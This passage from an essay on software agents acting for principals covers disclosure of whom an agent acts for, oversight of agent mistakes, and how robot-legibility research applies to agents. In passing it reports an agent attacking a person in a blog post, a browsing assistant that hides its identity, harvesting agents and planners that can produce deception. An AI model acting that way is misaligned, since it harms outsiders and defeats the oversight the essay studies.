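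Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, which it says does not identify itself while browsing. Both moves rely on contract law.

Contract law is useful to Amazon because its customers have agreed to its terms. Pike had no contract with the people who ran the agent that emailed him, so a contract victory for Amazon would do little to help someone like him. It could also expose ordinary users to lawsuits. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue its own customers, since the court decided that the customers are the ones accessing the site.

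A website that blocks agents also limits what its customers can do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. It would require agents to state their purpose and whom they act for. In return, platforms would have to publish their rules for agents and restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available.

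This is a fair bargain, and it helps separate Amazon's stronger objections from its weaker ones. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, which would be a concrete harm, though Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages. That may hurt its business, but it is a weak reason to stop customers from shopping through an agent.

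Jack has a reasonable claim to use an agent for his clinic appointments because he is entitled to manage them. The argument doesn't extend to people's inboxes, because nobody is entitled to Pike's attention.

### Must an agent name its principal?

Naming who an agent acts for can reveal too much. A tenant may want her agent to ask a housing authority about unsafe wiring without her landlord finding out, and today she can ask anonymously by phone. Records that make an agent traceable can also become a form of surveillance. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give the example of a medical agent, whose mistakes have to be traceable but whose records may contain intimate details about patients.

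Part of the answer is to require agents to disclose less when less is at stake. An agent that asks about opening hours doesn't have to say whom it is asking for, but one that cancels an appointment should have to show that it acts for the person whose appointment it is. It could do this through selective disclosure, which lets someone prove one fact while keeping the rest private. Jenkins and colleagues recommend research on selective disclosure and on layered records, which show different people different amounts of information.

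The clinic might then see only a case number and confirmation that the agent's principal holds the appointment. The agent's operator would keep the principal's name and reveal it if a dispute required it. People would still have to trust the operator with the records, and somebody would have to decide which disputes justify opening them.

Claims about who an agent acts for can also be forged. Anyone can write "I am authorised to act for Joan Morgan" in an email. Signatures make it much harder to impersonate a known company, but a fraudster can register a new website, publish a key there and sign requests with it. The signatures would be valid, but they would prove only that the fraudster controls that key. An operator who wants to avoid attention can also leave requests unsigned.

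A registry such as the one Blycha and colleagues propose would check who each agent acts for. But if websites admitted only registered agents, they might shut out hobbyists and people who can't easily prove their identity. The registry's managers would also gain a lot of power over who can use agents. It seems more reasonable to demand strong proof for actions that could make someone lose money or medical care, and to let unregistered agents ask questions.

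### Stopping the agent and getting the appointment back

Jenkins and colleagues argue that to oversee an agent effectively, a person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. They are writing about people responsible for an agent, who often lack some of these. Joan has none of them. The receptionist can block an email address, but the agent may be able to write from another one.

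Jack or the company that runs the agent can stop it by withdrawing its permission. A credential that expires after one cancellation would prevent the agent from repeating its mistake the next day. But outsiders need a way to reach someone who can intervene, which Scott Shambaugh didn't have when an agent attacked him in a blog post. Most recipients would find an address for someone who can suspend the agent more useful than the name of its AI model.

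The clinic is in the best position to prevent the damage. Before releasing Joan's slot, it could text the phone number in her file and hold the slot for a few hours so she can reply that she hadn't cancelled. This check works even if the agent is unsigned or lying, and it catches mistakes by human callers. But the clinic can't offer the slot to someone else straight away, and it needs a rule for patients who don't reply.

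If a mistake costs the victim money, a quick correction may not be enough. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight by mistake, she may have to buy a more expensive ticket and then find out who should pay for it. Very few public documents about agents explain how outsiders can challenge an agent's actions, so she would probably start with the airline. If the airline had kept the agent's signature and credential with the cancellation, it could tell her which company to claim against, or at least pass on her complaint without revealing the principal's name.

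## Which findings about robots apply to software agents?

A pedestrian can often see where a robot is going in time to get out of its way. People affected by a software agent usually learn afterwards what it was doing, as Joan Morgan did when she reached the clinic and found her appointment gone. Research on robots could help designers give people earlier warning, but few researchers have tested its findings on agents. Most claims that a finding applies to agents are therefore inferences, and they depend on how similar the two situations are.

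### What legible movement depends on

A stranger can tell a robot's goal from its movement because the encounter normally meets five conditions. Few of these conditions hold when people know a software agent only through its messages.

| Condition | Delivery robot on a pavement | Agent that emails a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of possible goals | Passing on the left or the right | Open-ended, and the agent can pursue several goals at once |
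| An expectation of efficient action | People expect a fairly direct path | People have no shared idea of what is efficient for an agent |
| A continuous view of the action | The pedestrian sees most of it | The receptionist sees a message now and then |
| A shared time and place | The next move happens here, within seconds | The next action may come days later, or at another clinic |
| A chance to respond | She can step aside, and the robot may react | She can answer an email, but not a completed web form |

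A robot can't drive through two doorways at once, so evidence that it is heading for one is evidence that it isn't heading for the other. But a software agent can book an appointment for a patient and also record the clinic's free slots for the company that runs the agent. The clinic's receptionist may also not think of the right goal. Similarly, the Philadelphia police would not have thought that the sender of a tip about a murder might be inventing a task for a software test.

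The legibility formulas treat a detour as evidence because detours take time and energy. If a human assistant rang forty clinics, a receptionist could reasonably conclude that the appointment was urgent or hard to get. An agent can send forty messages with almost no effort, so she couldn't conclude much from them. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out that designers can usually assume people expect a moving object to take a short path, but that people's expectations about tasks vary widely.

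People seem to expect AI systems to act rationally. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment with a game in which each player picks a number and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all pick zero. Participants picked zero more often against language models than against people. Of 11 who did so and explained why, six mentioned the models' ability to reason and four expected the models to cooperate. Expecting an agent to be rational helps a receptionist only if she also knows its goal and what resources its actions use.

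Some planning research no longer assumes that the observer watches the robot continuously. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the observer knows the possible goals but sees only side effects of the robot's actions, and only after it has finished. The robot can still choose actions whose side effects fit few goals. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) also allows for goals that change partway through, as they would if a patient sent his agent new instructions. Both methods assume that the observer has a good model of how actions produce what she sees, but a receptionist who finds a new booking on her screen has no such model.

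A person who gets an email from a software agent has an advantage over a pedestrian who meets a robot, because she has minutes to think and can ask a question. The planning research that Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed assumes an observer who only watches, so it doesn't make use of this advantage.

### Planning separate actions for an observer

An agent has no path to bend, since its work consists of separate actions such as sending a message or choosing a slot. Researchers in automated planning have adapted legibility to actions of this kind. Chakraborti and colleagues define three properties of a plan:

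- An explicable plan is close to what an observer who knows the goal expects. This is what Dragan called predictable movement.
- A legible plan leaves the observer with few possible goals.
- A predictable plan, in their sense, leaves few ways in which the agent could finish once the observer has seen its first actions.

A plan can be explicable without being predictable. A receptionist may find nothing odd about an agent's request for a Thursday appointment, but still not know whether it will accept the first time she offers, ask for another, or consult the patient.

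*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) puts these properties into a single mathematical framework. The planner models how each action changes the observer's beliefs, and it is rewarded for producing the beliefs its designer wants. Rewarding belief in the true goal produces legible behaviour, and rewarding belief in a false one produces deception.

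In one example, an agent has to stack lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The quickest first move for both words is to lift the S out of the way. A legible agent spelling ARMS instead starts by putting the R on the A. An observer can then infer the word, because RAMS would now take more effort to spell than ARMS. The robot's swing to the right on its way to the right-hand doorway works similarly, since it would waste effort if the robot were going left.

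The inference fails if the observer suspects a trick. Miura and Zilberstein note that most models of goal inference assume the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. An observer who thinks the agent is trying to mislead her might take a move towards one goal as a sign that it is pursuing the other. A receptionist has reason to be suspicious from the start, because anyone who writes to her knows that she will read the message.

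*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) extends legibility to series of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. Its method did better than earlier ones in several simulated scenarios, but a simulation can't show whether a person would interpret the actions correctly.

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot's first actions can show people what it will do next. Participants knew that a simulated robot had to visit all of five or six targets, but not in what order. The robot could choose its first target to make the rest of the order obvious, even if this made the trip longer. Participants saw it visit zero, one or two targets and then clicked on the others in the order they expected.

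Among the 200 people whose answers were included, accuracy was highest when the planner had assumed the number of targets they actually saw, although two-target planning was not significantly better than one-target planning. The planner's estimates of how well people would do on each layout correlated strongly with how well they did (0.87). Some people who saw the robot make two odd opening moves found it easy to predict, while others found it misleading. In a follow-up with a real robot, 14 people had to prepare the later targets before the robot arrived. They succeeded more often with the robot that planned for an observer, and 12 of them preferred it.

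An agent could do something similar when it has several things to arrange. Suppose a patient needs a blood test, a scan and a consultation, and only one order works once the scan has a date. Booking the scan first would then let the clinic predict the order of the appointments. This is an inference from an experiment that used targets on a screen. Fisac and colleagues' participants could see every target, knew the robot's goal, and had practised finding short routes themselves, whereas a receptionist may not know that the agent has a second appointment to arrange.

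### What is a promise from an agent worth?

Suppose an agent emails a clinic to ask about appointments, and the receptionist can think of two explanations. She gives a probability of 0.6 to "booking for a patient" and 0.4 to "harvesting availability", which means collecting the clinic's free slots for some other use. The agent promises to hold only one slot. Suppose that bookers make this promise with probability 0.5 and harvesters with probability 0.1. All the figures in this example are invented. Bayes' rule then gives:

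P(booking | promise) = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.88

The calculation is the same as for a robot approaching two doorways, with the promise in place of the movement. A robot has to drive further to fake a destination, but a harvester can copy the promise without extra effort. Once harvesters make the promise as often as bookers do, the receptionist can't use it to tell them apart, and her probability stays at 0.6.

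| What the agent does | Probability if booking | Probability if harvesting | Receptionist's new probability of booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to hold one slot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Makes the same promise after harvesters have copied it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Makes the same promise after harvesters have overused it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Gives the record number of a real patient | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

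The evidence comes from the ratio between the two middle columns, which stays high when the action is hard or expensive for a dishonest agent, even if it is easy for an honest one. A patient's own agent can supply his record number at once, but a harvester would need a different patient's number for every clinic it contacts. A £20 deposit that the clinic keeps if nobody turns up would also work, since a harvester holding slots at 500 clinics would lose £10,000, but it would deter some patients who have little money.

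A promise can be stronger evidence if breaking it is penalized. If the clinic can detect a second booking, and can identify and block the operator responsible, a harvester has a reason not to promise to make only one.

As long as the promise is still informative, its absence counts against an agent. An agent that doesn't make the promise would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, even if it is honest and its designer had never heard of the convention. Similarly, untrained people in the car experiments came to feel less safe with a car that had no light strip.

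*Legible Shared Autonomy* similarly scores a single action by dividing its probability under the intended goal by its probability under the closest rival goal, then taking the logarithm. The promise scores about 1.61 while harvesters rarely make it and 0 once they have copied it. The researchers tested the method on operators rather than bystanders, with 20 people controlling a robot arm in simulation and 15 controlling a real one.

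A rival explanation the receptionist hasn't considered can also ruin the evidence. Suppose half of the 0.4 probability that a booking isn't genuine belongs to resellers, who book slots to sell them and are as likely as honest bookers to promise to hold only one. The promise then raises the probability of a genuine booking to 0.71 instead of 0.88, and also raises the probability of a reseller from 0.20 to 0.24. The promise scores 0 because it doesn't distinguish resellers from honest bookers. Adding a third doorway had the same effect on the robot's detour.

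In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) extended their framework so that an agent can plan messages and actions together. In one example, an agent moves through a maze with five possible goals. Its path makes two of them unlikely, the message "green" makes a third unlikely, and "square" a fourth. The agent needs fewer words because it waits to send them until its movement has made some goals unlikely.

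In these examples, the observer assumes that agents send true messages at one fixed rate and false ones at another. With rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the model reproduces the receptionist's probability of 0.88. If the agent repeated its promise, the model would raise her probability to 0.97, even though a harvester could repeat it too. Fixed rates are a reasonable assumption for a robot that sorts rubbish and sometimes makes mistakes, but a poor one for strangers who gain from being believed, because they can choose how often they lie. Some examples include a penalty for sending a message, but it is the same for true and false messages, so it doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

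### How well do people predict AI models?

The closest evidence on whether strangers can predict agents comes from studies of language models, which choose an agent's actions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people recruited online how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

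People revised their estimates in consistent ways. For example, someone who sees a model solve an advanced calculus problem may expect it to solve basic calculus problems too, which would be a sound conclusion about a student but can be wrong about a model. Vafa and colleagues used these judgements to estimate which questions people would trust different models with. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones, because a short exchange made people overconfident about what else the models could do.

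Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, similarly found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and so misjudge its overall performance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites research in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance, and a study in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

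These studies were about whether a model would succeed, but a receptionist more often needs to know what an agent will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) is closer to this need. Participants made choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategic games. They then predicted what the AI model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they were close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals also predicted choices similar to their own.

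The researchers describe these two errors with a formula:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

ρ measures how far a person projects her own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how fully she anticipates the difference between the AI and people. Someone who predicts the AI correctly has ρ = 0 and r = 1.

In another invented example, a receptionist would wait 2 days to see her own doctor rather than any doctor, people on average would wait 6, and an agent will wait up to 14. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, she expects the agent to accept a wait of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 days. She may therefore not offer it an appointment 14 days away, which it would have accepted.

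People projected their own preferences onto other people about as much as onto the AI, but they predicted other people much more accurately, so projection evidently works better for predicting humans. Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the same guesses might be more accurate for newer models if those models choose more as people do. They expect people to keep projecting their own preferences whatever the model does.

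Newer models may also be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models act more coherently, so a statistical procedure given some of a model's answers can better predict its other decisions. This is compatible with the finding that people's predictions get worse, because the procedure uses many answers, while a receptionist may have a single email and a lifetime of experience with people. Nobody has shown that the extra coherence would help her.

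### Which robot findings carry over?

Six findings recur across the research on robots and cars, and a seventh comes mainly from the hallway study of distracted walkers. No experiment has tested any of them on strangers who receive messages from an agent acting for someone else.

| Robot finding | For software agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text beats codes | Likely to hold for understanding | Inference |
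| Convey the part of the intention that the other person needs | Likely to hold | Partly tested, with a persuasive chatbot |
| Confidence is no sign of understanding | Likely to hold | Tested on predictions about language models |
| Signals must match deeds | Holds with changes | Inference |
| Say what will happen next | Holds with changes | Inference |
| Exposure teaches | Mostly fails | Tested on predictions about AI, not on agents' messages |
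| Movement can help people who aren't paying attention | Fails | Inference |

People understood short texts on the robot Spot far better than its lights, because they could already read. The same applies to software agents. A clinic receptionist needs no training to understand "I am an AI booking for Jack Morgan", but would need it to understand an icon or a signed web request. Text doesn't give the receptionist a reason to believe the agent, though. A passer-by who reads "TURNING LEFT" can watch the robot turn, while the receptionist may have no way to check the agent's claim.

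In the hallway experiments, the robot that signalled its destination ranked last, because people needed to know which side of the hallway it would take. An agent would make a similar mistake if it carefully described its AI model but didn't say whether it was allowed to accept a Friday appointment. The persuasive chatbot test supports this, because people resisted the chatbot more when they saw its instructions, but not when they saw only an AI label. Designers would still have to find out what each recipient needs, since a receptionist and a volunteer who maintains software need different facts.

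People who saw Spot give no signal were usually wrong about its next action but still fairly confident. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that a fluent answer from an AI model can also make people confident in wrong predictions. A company should therefore test an agent's messages by asking recipients what the agent will do next, rather than whether the message was clear.

### What has to change

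People trusted a van that lit a yielding signal before braking less than one that braked early. They could see within a second whether the signal was right. An agent may act on another website a week after sending its message, so its words and actions need to match at least as much, but the recipient can't check whether they do. The agent's own assurances are also weak evidence because, as Shi and DiFranzo warn, the system that acted may also write the explanation and confidence statement that justify its action. Only 4 of the 63 documents they examined clearly described an independent check of the result.

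Even without any intent to mislead, an agent may misjudge its own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. This experiment left out the step-by-step reasoning that agents often use, although another in the same study included reasoning models. Keeping to one slot is also easier than writing a program. Still, a designer would do better to enforce the limit with ordinary software and base the wording of the promise on that limit, so that "This agent can hold only one slot" is true whatever the model tries to do.

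A car that truthfully showed it was braking misled pedestrians, and a display announcing that the car would yield avoided the problem. An agent should also say what it will do next, but this usually depends on the reply, so it would have to say something like "I can accept any time on Thursday. If you have none, I will ask Mr Morgan and reply by Wednesday." A robot needs such conditions less because the pedestrian can see it change course. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in phrasing or formatting can determine whether a model performs well, in ways that are hard to predict. An agent that chooses freely at each step may therefore not do what it said if the receptionist words her answer unusually, which is another reason to set its limits in software.

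### What fails

People learned what a robot's turn lights meant from one demonstration, but that robot used the same lights for the same move each time. Software agents give people less to learn from, because two agents that write in the same style may run on different models with different instructions, and an operator can change both overnight. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, switched between models from several companies.

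The direct evidence is also discouraging. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI agents compared with themselves and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In the study by He and colleagues, experienced participants did no better than the rest. A clinic receptionist who deals with the same supplier's agent every day might learn how it behaves, but neither study tested repeated contact with one agent that always does the same job.

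A robot's readable movement seemed to help distracted walkers in the hallway even though they didn't report noticing it. A software agent's message can't help this way, because a receptionist has to read it to learn anything from it. If an agent cancels an appointment through a web form while she is on the phone, the clinic's software has to bring the change to her attention.

A receptionist could perhaps learn to read a standard notice, even if she can't get to know the agents that send it. People in the car experiments understood a light band within three encounters. If every agent stated its principal, its limits and its next step in the same order, a receptionist who received several notices a day would soon know where to look and notice when a line was missing. But harvesters could copy the layout as easily as the promise, so the clinic's software would still have to check the important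 lines.
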